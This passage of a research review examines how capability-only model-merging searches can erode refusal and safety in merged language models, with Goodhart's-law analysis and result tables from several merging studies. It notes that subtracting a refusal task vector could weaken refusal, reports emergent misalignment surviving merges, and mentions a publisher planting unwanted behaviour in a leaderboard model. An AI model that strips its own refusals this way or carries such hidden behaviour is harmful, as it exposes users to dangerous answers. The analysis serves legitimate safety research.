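A merge can lose safety when the search drops the parent model that supplies it. Refusals do not raise a mathematics score. In linear averaging, the coefficients add up to one, so a larger share for a parent trained to refuse leaves a smaller share for the mathematics model. Selecting on the mathematics score therefore tends to favor reducing the share of the parent trained to refuse.

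*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that can easily lose a parent model's contribution. It sets one coefficient per parent, and its starting candidates include each parent on its own, with all other coefficients at zero. After each round, the best merges replace the original parents. If none of these merges contains anything from a particular parent, later rounds cannot restore it.

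The search can also choose negative coefficients, down to −1, which subtract a parent's task vector. In the two-weight example, a coefficient of −0.3 for the refusal parent and 1 for the medical parent gives merged weights of (0.68, 2.53). The first weight, which refusal training had raised, falls well below its base value. Subtracting a task vector for toxic text made GPT-2 less toxic, so subtracting one for refusal could plausibly make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

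The parent that refuses is often a general chat model with other useful skills. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) combined an instruction-following model with a mathematics model and scored candidates on both skills. Scoring instruction following favors merges that retain more from that parent, which may preserve some of its tendency to refuse. The experiments did not test whether it does.

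Safety can also fall by chance when several recipes tie on capability. Suppose five recipes have the same medical score and safety scores of 95, 92, 88, 80 and 65. A search that measures only the medical score picks one of them arbitrarily and gets an average safety score of 84, although the recipe with 95 is just as good at medicine.

Candidates often have nearly equal capability scores. On Knowledge Crosswords, a reasoning test, Jiang and colleagues report that the best single parent and the merges found by three different searches all had test accuracies of 39.2% or 39.3%. Their validation sets usually have 200 questions, too few to tell many of the candidates apart.

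Recipes with equal capability scores could still differ a lot in safety. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's answers were to changes in its weights. Before safety training, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Two recipes that differ mainly along a direction that matters for refusal might therefore answer science questions about equally well but refuse at very different rates.

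Finally, a search can fit the quirks of its validation data. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, Jiang and colleagues' search produced a merge that scored 42.9% on the validation questions, compared with 38.6% for the best parent. The gain disappeared on the test questions, where the merge scored 22.4% and the parent 23.2%. But when Agarwal and colleagues searched using 30% of each benchmark and checked the results on the other 70%, the improvements generally carried over.

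Overfitting does not necessarily make the safety loss worse. If half the variance in the capability scores is luck unrelated to safety, the expected safety loss in the earlier example falls from 7.5 points to 5.3. The true capability gain falls by the same proportion, so the developer still loses the same amount of safety for each point of true capability gain.

Benchmark quirks that reward compliance are more worrying. A benchmark normally counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If a medical validation set includes questions about overdoses or poisons that a cautious model declines to answer, merge recipes with weaker refusal will score higher on those questions. This would produce a negative correlation between benchmark scores and refusal even if refusal training did no damage to medical knowledge.

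### Goodhart's law

These problems are related to Goodhart's law, often paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four types, each of which has a counterpart in merging.

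The regressional type arises because a high score reflects both the real goal and whatever else raises the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score is the goal plus random noise, so the winner's true quality is usually lower than its score. If a developer wants a good and safe medical model but measures only medical accuracy, luck on the validation questions can also raise the score, and a weaker tendency to refuse may too. Manheim and Garrabrant say that every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest type to beat, since statistics can correct for the expected shortfall. For safety, though, the correction requires an estimate of r, which a developer can't get without measuring the safety of some candidates.

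Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Among chat models with ordinary training, the more capable ones might usually be safer. That pattern is a poor guide to merges like Sakana AI's winning recipe, which amplified the parents' changes to the base model, or to merges from searches that allow negative coefficients. *Embedded Agency* notes that this type of Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply.

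In the causal type, two traits are correlated, but an intervention that raises one doesn't necessarily raise the other. Released chat models that follow instructions well may also refuse reliably, because their developers trained them to do both. Merging in another parent to improve instruction following doesn't repeat the training that produced the refusals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example: if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that may be no better.

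Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person running the search. People who publish parent models may have such goals, whereas an optimizer such as CMA-ES has none. A publisher who knows that others choose parents from a leaderboard could tune a model to score well there and also give it a behaviour that its users would not want.

Goodhart's law concerns measures that stand in for a goal, so it doesn't fit cases where the developer never intended the capability score to represent safety. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) separates negative side effects from reward hacking, in which evolution exploits a badly specified fitness function. If a merge really is better at medicine but refuses less often, the drop in refusals is closer to a side effect, and a more accurate medical test would not fix it.

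How much safety is lost depends partly on rare candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Long tails make harm more likely. The example with normal distributions assumes thin tails, so it would underestimate the risk if a few recipes produced highly capable models that had lost nearly all their tendency to refuse.

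### Why the loss may be small

Training can change every weight, and training for capability alone has caused large losses in safety. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three chat models on tasks such as mathematics problems that the models generated themselves, with no reward for safety. The models' refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 training steps, mostly in the first 200.

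A merge search has much less freedom. Agarwal and colleagues' searches set only one to eight numbers for models with 4 or 8 billion weights. Apart from the extra effects of methods such as TIES, every candidate is the base plus some combination of the same few task vectors. The search can therefore find a model with weaker refusal only if one of these combinations weakens it.

Even a few coefficients can be enough to make a merge less safe. When a safe chat model is averaged with an unsafe expert, a single coefficient can move the merge all the way from one to the other. Agarwal and colleagues note that small changes to a merge weight can produce qualitatively different behaviour. Repeated rounds of search can also widen the range of effective coefficients. EvoGM limits coefficients to between −1 and 1 in each round, but the new parents are combinations of the old ones. With ten parents,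 the effective coefficient of an original task vector could in principle reach 10 after the second round. Abrantes and colleagues expand the search space further by evolving the boundaries between groups of weights.

Selection may also lower safety only slightly if the parents and the merges between them are all very safe. If the standard deviation of safety in the earlier example were 1 point instead of 6, selecting among 100 candidates would lower safety by only about 1.3 points. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merges of safety-trained parents almost never gave harmful answers to a set of plain harmful requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which merging improved safety.

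Safe parents are an encouraging sign, but a search can also go beyond them by using negative coefficients or coefficients that add up to more than one. To find out how much safety varies among the merges a search can reach, a developer would have to build and test a sample of them. The same sample could be used to estimate r.

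## Safety results when the search scored capability alone

Only one published study appears to have tested the safety of merges that an evolutionary search chose for capability alone. Hammoud and colleagues ran such searches on three sets of parent models and compared the chosen merges with those from a grid search, which tries combinations of settings from a fixed list. The evolutionary search produced the less safe merge in seven of eight comparisons and the less accurate one in the same seven, so it did not simply trade safety for capability.

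### How the study compared the searches

The five models in the study have 7 or 8 billion weights each. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are general chat models with refusal training. MAmmoTH-2 specializes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), OpenBioLLM in biomedicine, and WizardMath in mathematics. Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral with MAmmoTH, Llama with OpenBioLLM, and Mistral with both MAmmoTH and WizardMath.

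The table shows each parent's alignment score, its percentage of safe answers to the 1,733 BeaverTails prompts. The other columns show accuracy on the tests for that parent's merges. ARC consists of science questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

| Parent | Alignment score | STEM | Biomedicine | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 91.5 | 49.6 | – | 54.4 | 73.5 |
| MAmmoTH | 64.8 | 53.1 | – | 57.2 | 70.6 |
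| WizardMath | 80.0 | – | – | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama | 97.9 | – | 68.9 | – | – |
| OpenBioLLM | 48.3 | – | 71.8 | – | – |

The evolutionary search needed questions on which to score its candidates, and the specialists supplied them. Each specialist saw a few examples, wrote new questions in its own field and then answered them, which gave 1,000 pairs of questions and answers for each set of parents. The fitness function measured how closely a merge's predictions matched the specialist's answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss for one answer is

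loss = average of −ln(probability that the merge gives to each token of the specialist's answer)

The search looked for the merge recipe with the lowest loss. A merge that gives every token a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, while one that gives every token a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20.

This score rewards resemblance to the specialist as well as knowledge. Suppose the specialist wrote that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. A merge that tends to write that mitochondria supply the cell with energy gets a higher loss, although its answer is just as good. A multiple-choice benchmark would give both models the same mark.

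CMA-ES ran for 100 steps and set the merge coefficients along with the other settings of TIES, DARE-TIES or SLERP. The grid search did not use the specialists' questions. The researchers tried many settings and, as they did for every method, reported the merge with the highest accuracy in the specialist's field, so the grid search also selected for capability, but by a different score. The study has no merges chosen at random and doesn't report the safety of the rejected candidates, so its results can't be used to estimate r, the correlation between capability and safety across candidates.

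### Safety and accuracy of the winners

The table shows the results of both searches. For the merges with three parents, the accuracy columns give ARC first and WinoGrande second.

| Parents | Merge method | Alignment, grid | Alignment, evolution | Accuracy, grid | Accuracy, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
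| Mistral, MAmmoTH | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 59.2 / 74.8 | 56.2 / 73.2 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 / 74.6 | 57.0 / 74.0 |

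Llama's alignment score of 97.9 means that it gave about 36 unsafe answers to the 1,733 prompts. Its TIES merge from the grid search gave about 185, and the one from the evolutionary search gave about 350. The grid merge therefore lost about half as much safety as the evolutionary one. The Mistral merges lost more. Even the safest one in the table, the grid merge with three parents, scored 15 points below Mistral itself.

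The largest drop in safety came from a merge of three parents. This TIES merge, found by evolutionary search, gave unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts and scored about 16 points below MAmmoTH, its least safe parent. Two of the evolved merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH also scored below both parents. A merge can therefore be less safe than its least safe parent, although *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that this doesn't happen when a base model is merged with its own chat version.

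Safety and accuracy moved in the same direction in all eight comparisons, whereas a simple trade-off would have produced merges that were less safe but more capable. The evolved TIES and DARE-TIES merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH were both less accurate and less safe than MAmmoTH alone, so a developer would have no reason to use them. The search could have found more accurate recipes, since it did find some when Hammoud and colleagues added safety examples to its score.

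It seems more likely that the evolutionary search found recipes that were worse overall, and that refusal declined more than knowledge. In the TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM, accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the grid search, and the alignment score was 9.5 points lower. Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

The SLERP merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM is the exception. Although both searches ignored safety, the evolutionary search chose a merge that scored 3.7 points higher on safety and 0.1 points higher on accuracy than the grid search's choice.

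The merges of Llama and OpenBioLLM also show how much safety can vary when accuracy is practically the same. The study includes LM-Cocktail, a method that calculates the weights of the models directly instead of searching for them. It measures each model's loss on sample questions and gives more weight to models with a lower loss:

weight of a model = exp(−its loss) ÷ sum of exp(−loss) over all the models

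With two models and losses of 1.0 and 1.5, for example, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. LM-Cocktail reached an accuracy of 74.1 and an alignment score of 92.6. The three grid merges also had an accuracy of 74.1, with alignment scores of 89.3, 89.3 and 82.3. The evolved SLERP merge had the highest accuracy, 74.2, and an alignment score of 86.0. Choosing the most accurate of these five merges would therefore raise accuracy by 0.1 points over LM-Cocktail and lower the alignment score by 6.6 points.

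LM-Cocktail did not protect safety in every case. With three parents and no safety examples, its merge scored 62.3 on alignment, also below MAmmoTH's score. Some of the safety loss therefore occurs without an evolutionary search.

### Changing the questions closed the gap

Hammoud and colleagues repeated the capability-only search for the TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM, but replaced the questions that the specialist had written with 1,000 questions from the validation sets of the biomedical benchmarks. Models still wrote the answers, and the fitness function still did not measure safety. The alignment score rose from 79.8 to 89.7, and accuracy rose from 73.2 to 73.8.

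Better questions removed the whole safety gap between the two searches and most of the accuracy gap. The grid merge had scored 89.3 for safety and 74.1 for accuracy, and the new merge's accuracy was 73.8. This result makes it hard to blame evolutionary search in general for the TIES merge's lower safety. However, the new merge was still about 8 points less safe than Llama.

The study doesn't establish why the questions mattered so much. OpenBioLLM's answers to its own questions may have contained more of its usual style, so the search could lower the loss by making the merge resemble OpenBioLLM, which is much less safe than Llama. Benchmark questions may lead to shorter answers that depend more on knowledge. But resemblance to a specialist can't fully explain the Mistral merges that were less safe than every parent. The researchers tried benchmark questions only with Llama and OpenBioLLM,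 so it's unclear whether such questions would have prevented the drop to 49.1.

### How reliable the scores are

Hammoud and colleagues report one score per setting in their main results, without error bars or repeated runs. With 1,733 prompts, the standard error of an alignment score is about one point, so the choice of prompts can't account for gaps of 9 to 27 points. The parent models' scores were also stable across two tables, at 91.5 and 91.6 for Mistral and 64.8 and 65.0 for MAmmoTH.

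The search itself is a larger source of uncertainty. CMA-ES and DARE both involve chance, and a different set of questions from the specialists could favour a different recipe. A second run might therefore find a considerably safer or less safe merge. The separate searches for TIES and DARE-TIES offer some reassurance, because their evolved merges differed by at most one point in alignment score for each set of parents. But both searches used the same kind of specialist data, so they could have shared its faults. The eight comparisons are much weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would be.

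Safety tests of other searched merges could show whether the pattern holds, but they are hard to find. No published test appears to cover the Japanese mathematics models that Akiba and colleagues found by evolutionary search. One parent of those models was WizardMath, and Hammoud and colleagues found that the same version gave unsafe answers to a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts. That result is weak evidence about the merge's safety, because the safety of the other two parents is unknown and the recipe the search selected amplified the changes from all three.

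The fitness functions also differed. Akiba and colleagues counted correct final answers that came with reasoning in Japanese, so a candidate gained nothing by reproducing a parent's exact wording. If resemblance to an unsafe specialist caused much of the safety loss in the Llama experiment, the Japanese search may have avoided that problem. Other researchers could test the released models on the BeaverTails prompts, ideally in English and Japanese.

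### Selecting parents by accuracy

A search can also choose which parents to include. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested a simple search of this kind in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, a study of how long to train specialists before merging them. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on five subjects: mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. Each subject had about 10,000 training examples, and the safety examples came from BeaverTails.

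For each specialist, the researchers found the training step at which validation loss was lowest. They saved eight versions of each specialist, trained for between a quarter and five times that many steps, and merged the five specialists at each of the eight stages.

One of the five merge methods, greedy soup, adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merge's score on held-out questions. The score measures accuracy, so refusing harmful requests doesn't raise it. If a merge of the mathematics and code specialists scored 58 and adding the safety specialist lowered this to 57, greedy soup would reject the safety specialist, however much it improved refusal.

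The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that each merge refused when every specialist had stopped training at its lowest validation loss.

| Merge method | 0.8 billion weights | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 6.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Simple averaging | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
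| DARE-TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

Models merged by greedy soup rarely refused, and with five times as much training their refusal rates fell to 2.0, 2.5 and 7.0%. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that selecting for accuracy may exclude the safety specialist when including it would lower accuracy. This is plausible, but their results don't isolate the effect. Simple averaging always includes the safety specialist, with a weight of one fifth, yet its average refusal rate across all three model sizes and eight amounts of training was 10.9%, compared with 11.0% for greedy soup.

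The similar rates could have different causes. Greedy soup may have dropped the safety specialist, while simple averaging may have kept it but given it too little weight to have much effect. The merges did differ in accuracy. With 4 billion weights, greedy soup averaged 56.3% and simple averaging 48.1%. But the paper doesn't list the specialists that greedy soup kept, and its refusal results don't include the original Qwen models or the safety specialist alone, so it isn't possible to tell how much the selection reduced refusal.

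The choice of merge method had a much clearer effect. With 4 billion weights, the TIES merge, which included all five specialists, refused more than twice as many harmful requests as the greedy soup merge. Kozodoi and colleagues think the safety specialist's changes to the weights are concentrated enough to survive when TIES discards small and conflicting changes. They used one model family and ran each method that involves randomness only once. They could isolate the effect of selection by repeating the greedy search with the safety specialist as a required parent.

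### Merges of safe parents

Hammoud and colleagues included at least one parent with a low alignment score in every merge. When all the parents are safe, merges with hand-set coefficients can remain very safe on fixed prompts. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* fine-tuned six chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five harmless datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. It then merged the five versions of each chat model in pairs, for ten merges per model.

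The researchers gave the merges harmful requests from AdvBench, a public prompt set. The merges of the two Llama 2 chat models gave no harmful answers. For the other four chat models, the average attack success rate was no more than 4%. The parent models' rates were also near zero.

This result is the best available baseline for harmless merging, but the fine-tuning was light. Each parent was trained on its dataset only once, at a low learning rate, and kept its tendency to refuse. Other harmless fine-tuning has destroyed refusal, for example in experiments by Guo and colleagues. The researchers also chose the merging coefficients themselves, and a search might have chosen more extreme values.

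*When Skills Meet Safety* shows that the original chat model also matters. The study tested 120 merges with hand-set coefficients on 400 fixed HarmBench prompts. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers agreed. Before merging, the attack success rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Mistral-7B.

Adding a harmless mathematics skill lowered the rate to as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Most of this drop came from how the classifiers judged requests for copyrighted text, so it probably wasn't a real gain in safety. For Mistral, the same kind of merge raised the rate. These merges were about as unsafe as those with a model fine-tuned to remove refusals, at 51 to 65%.

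The results of Hammoud and colleagues show a similar difference. OpenBioLLM was less safe than MAmmoTH, yet every merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM was safer than the corresponding merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH. The specialists differed in more than safety, so this comparison can't separate the chat model's effect from the specialist's. But it suggests that a specialist's alignment score alone is a poor guide to the safety of its merges.

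There is still no direct evidence on what happens when a capability-only search starts with parents that are all safe. Researchers could test this fairly easily with the models from *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* by searching for the most accurate merge of each set of parents and comparing its attack success rate with those of the hand-set merges. If the rates stayed near zero across repeated searches, the safety losses in the 2024 study would seem to come more from its unsafe specialists than from selecting for capability.

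## Whether a merged model behaves like any of its parents

A developer who has tested the parents may hope to skip testing the merge, relying on one of three claims. The range claim is that the merge scores between its parents on a safety test. The floor claim is weaker, requiring only that the merge score no worse than its worst parent. The no-novelty claim, which is about individual behaviours rather than scores, is that a merge never does something that none of its parents would do.

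If a merged model's safety score always falls within the range of its parents' scores, then the merge is never less safe than its less safe parent. A separate claim is that a merge answers only harmful requests that at least one parent answers. This neither implies the other two claims nor follows from them. Suppose two parents each answer 10 of 100 harmful requests, with no overlap. A merge that answers all 20 is less safe than either parent, although it answers nothing that both refused. Another merge might answer only 10 requests, all of which both parents refused. It would get the same score as its parents, but all of its failures would be new.

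Merges found by automatic search have scored lower on safety than all of their parents. In the study by Hammoud and colleagues, evolved TIES merges had alignment scores of 61.6 and 49.1, while the least safe parent scored about 65. A merge can also score higher than all of its parents. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which used hand-set coefficients, one merge of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B scored 44.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 42.4% for the base version and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned version.

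### Why averaging weights guarantees none of these claims

Averaging the weights of two models doesn't average their outputs, because a network multiplies the effects of successive layers. Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, u and v, and its output is u × v. It answers a certain harmful request if the output is above 3.5 and refuses otherwise.

| Model | u | v | Output | Response |
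|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Parent A | 3 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
| Parent B | 1 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| Average of A and B | 2 | 2 | 4 | Answers |

Both parents refuse the request and their average answers it, so all three claims fail at once. The size of the error depends on how far apart the parents are:

output of the average − average of the outputs = −(difference in u) × (difference in v) ÷ 4

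Here the differences are 2 and −2, which gives an error of 1. The error shrinks with the square of the distance between the parents, as in Song and Zheng's bound on the loss. But even a small error can change the response when the output is close to the threshold.

The output also depends on the merge coefficients. If A's share of the merge is t, the output is 3 + 4t(1 − t), which is above 3.5 when t is between about 15% and 85%.

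The floor claim could fail even if outputs were linear in the weights. Suppose a model answers a request when its output is above zero. Parent A's outputs on two harmful requests are 5 and −1, and parent B's are −1 and 5, so each parent answers one request. Averaging the parents' weights gives a merge with outputs of 2 and 2, so it answers both. On each request, one parent's strong tendency to comply outweighs the other's weak tendency to refuse.

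Searches can also use coefficients that take the merge outside the range between its parents. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* tried this by amplifying the change from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.4% at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0. The coefficients in Sakana AI's winning recipe added up to nearly 2, so amplification isn't always destructive, but the parents' scores are even less useful for predicting how this kind of merge will behave.

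### When a harmful behaviour carries over

A harmful behaviour in one parent may survive merging almost intact or disappear, depending on the other parent. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested this with models that show emergent misalignment, meaning that after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field, they also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The four models were versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

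The fine-tuning had produced adapters, which are small sets of weight changes added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Zhou and Rodolà merged the adapters with a coefficient λ that they set themselves:

merged adapter = (1 − λ) × (misaligned adapter) + λ × (partner's adapter)

The partner was either the other misaligned adapter for the same model or a harmless adapter trained on an unrelated task and rescaled to the same size. A language model judged the answers to general questions, and the misalignment rate was the share of coherent answers it rated as misaligned.

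The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. When both parents were misaligned, 100% means the merge's misalignment rate equals the weighted average of the parents' rates. For example, if the parents had rates of 30% and 20%, an equal mix with a rate of 23.75% would have retained 95%. When a misaligned model was merged with a benign one, 100% is the misaligned model's original rate.

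| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Merges of two misaligned parents kept 83 to 96% of the misaligned behaviour at every share tested, although the parents' training data came from different fields. When a misaligned parent was merged with an equal share of a benign one, about 1% or less remained. Merges with a benign partner fall between their parents, as the range claim predicts, but a developer could not have predicted from the parents' scores that an equal mix would be almost as free of broad misalignment as the benign parent.

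Merging removed less of the narrow behaviour that the model had been trained on than of the broad misalignment. When a benign adapter made up 40% of the merge with Qwen's bad-medical adapter, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the tendency to give bad medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà compared how much of each behaviour remained in 28 combinations of model and mixing share. Significantly more of the narrow behaviour remained in 22 of them, and significantly more of the broad behaviour in none. The Llama models showed the same pattern with two other merge partners, a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter.

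Broad safety questions are therefore a poor check on such a merge. A developer could ask a merge about gender roles or ruling the world, get acceptable answers, and release a model that still gives dangerous medical advice.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. They kept random subsets of each adapter's entries without merging it with another adapter. With 60% of the entries left, the models retained roughly 20 to 30% of the narrow behaviour and never more than about 10% of the broad behaviour. Keeping the largest quarter of the entries in Qwen's adapter preserved 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none.

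The partner's strength can also determine how the merged model behaves. When Zhou and Rodolà merged without rescaling, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter, which strongly favoured aligned answers, removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment.

The merge method also made a difference. With a 10% benign share in Qwen, linear averaging retained 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES retained 48%. Kozodoi and colleagues found that TIES preserved refusals much better than averaging. TIES gave the safer merge in both experiments, but it removed more of a parent's behaviour than averaging did in the first and kept more in the second, so neither result is a reliable guide to what TIES will do with other parents.

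### An ability that merging did not create

Zhou and Rodolà also looked for an ability that both parents largely lacked. They used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent had learned to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the instructions behind it. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together.

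Each oracle had to extract a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of the oracles had trained on. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. The merges, which included linear averages and TIES, scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, so the best merge did slightly better than both parents but only about half as well as joint training.

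The reason is partly geometric, because every weighted merge of two adapters combines the same two sets of changes. For Qwen3-8B, the best combination reproduced only 37% of the squared size of the jointly trained adapter, and using separate coefficients for each part of the network raised this to 40%. When the researchers gradually added the missing changes to the best combination, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing changes alone scored zero, so they were useful only together with what the parents had learned.

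This experiment modestly supports the no-novelty claim. If a dangerous ability also needs joint training, choosing better coefficients probably won't produce it. But the experiment covers only one ability, and a merge that can't copy a jointly trained model might still do something else that its parents don't.

All of these merges combined adapters with fixed weights, and no search chose the recipes. Hammoud and colleagues merged whole models, including parts that an adapter never changes. A search would also choose the mixing share for its effect on capability. With a benign partner, moving that share from 10% to 40% cut the retained misalignment in Qwen from 78% to 10%, so a share chosen only for capability could still greatly affect safety.

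### Is the base model a safety floor?

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that a merge of a base model with its own instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", because anyone can already download the base model and so the merge adds no new risk to the community.

The paper's results don't support the word "inherently". It reports results for nine merges of each pair, with the instruction-tuned model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. A safer model scores higher on ToxiGen, which tests for toxic output, and lower on WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge.

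| Model and test | Base | Range of the nine merges | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 57.8–59.3 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.2–58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP | 60.8 | 60.7–62.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | 56.2 | 57.2–58.8 | 56.4 |

All nine Qwen merges scored below both parents on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored above both parents on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The differences from the base are at most 2.6 points and the paper gives no error bars, so chance may explain some of them. Nine merges along one line are also very similar to each other, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments. The higher WMDP scores may also reflect better recall of facts in general, since most of the Gemma merges beat both parents on MMLU-Pro too.

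A larger problem is that safety fell quickly even when the merge was mostly the instruction-tuned model. The Gemma merge with a 10% share of the base model scored 58.2 on ToxiGen, compared with the 82.1 expected from linear interpolation between the parents' scores. A SLERP merge with the same share scored 76.2% on IFEval, almost the same as the instruction-tuned model's 77.1%.

That result also weakens the argument about public access. The Gemma base model scored 19.4% on IFEval, so it is hard to direct. A merge that follows instructions like a chat model but has lost much of its safety training could be more useful to a malicious user than the base model, even if both score the same on a safety test.

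The searched merges of Hammoud and colleagues are stronger evidence against a general floor, because some of them fell much further below every parent. They don't directly refute the narrower argument about merging a base model with its own chat version, since their parents were separately fine-tuned models. But they do show that averaging alone provides no floor, so the narrower argument needs another reason to expect one.

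### Merging two kinds of safety training

A merge can stay almost entirely within its parents' range and still lose a safety behaviour. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small chat model Gemma-3-1B-IT for different safety tasks. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a four-step scale of harmfulness, using the CARES dataset. They trained the other to refuse harmful requests, using WildJailbreak, a dataset of attacks disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

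The researchers merged the two models with equal weights and measured how often the merged model gave the right grade, refused disguised attacks, and answered harmless requests.

| Model | Correct harm grade | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
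| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges kept most of the refusal behavior but lost nearly all of the grading ability, so they would have been useless to a hospital that wanted to sort prompts by risk. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the merges probably often failed to give a grade. Judged by attack success rate alone, they would have looked successful, because they resisted attacks about three times as often as the original chat model.

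Most of these scores lie between those of the two parents, but people usually expect an equal mix to be more balanced than 81% of one skill and 13% of another. Choudhary and colleagues found that the task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the two kinds of training were not pushing the weights in opposite directions. The refusal task vector was four to five times larger than the other in every layer. Where the two vectors changed a weight in conflicting directions, TIES kept the refusal vector's direction 73.5% of the time.

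One reason for the difference in size was that the refusal parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on 9,000. The researchers therefore trained the refusal parent again on 9,000 examples, but still none of the merging methods preserved both skills. Linear averaging and SLERP produced merges that graded only 10.5% correctly, and the TIES merge graded 0.4% correctly. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

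Choudhary and colleagues think the rerun supports size as the immediate cause, but they note that less training also weakened the refusal parent, from 88.0% to 77.0%. Other causes are also possible. Zhou and Rodolà gave their benign adapters the same size as the misaligned ones, and an equal mix still removed the behaviour. Halving a task vector may be enough to remove the behaviour it adds, whatever the size of the other vector in the merge.

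The researchers also looked for the attention heads, small components that move information between words, that each model needed for its tasks. The merges still relied on 49 to 65% of the heads that the grading parent needed, yet they could not grade. Comparing the components that two models use therefore cannot replace testing their behavior.

The study used one small model, one pair of skills and equal weights set by hand. Other coefficients might have preserved more of the grading. A search that scored both skills might have found them, but one that scored only refusal would not have selected for grading.

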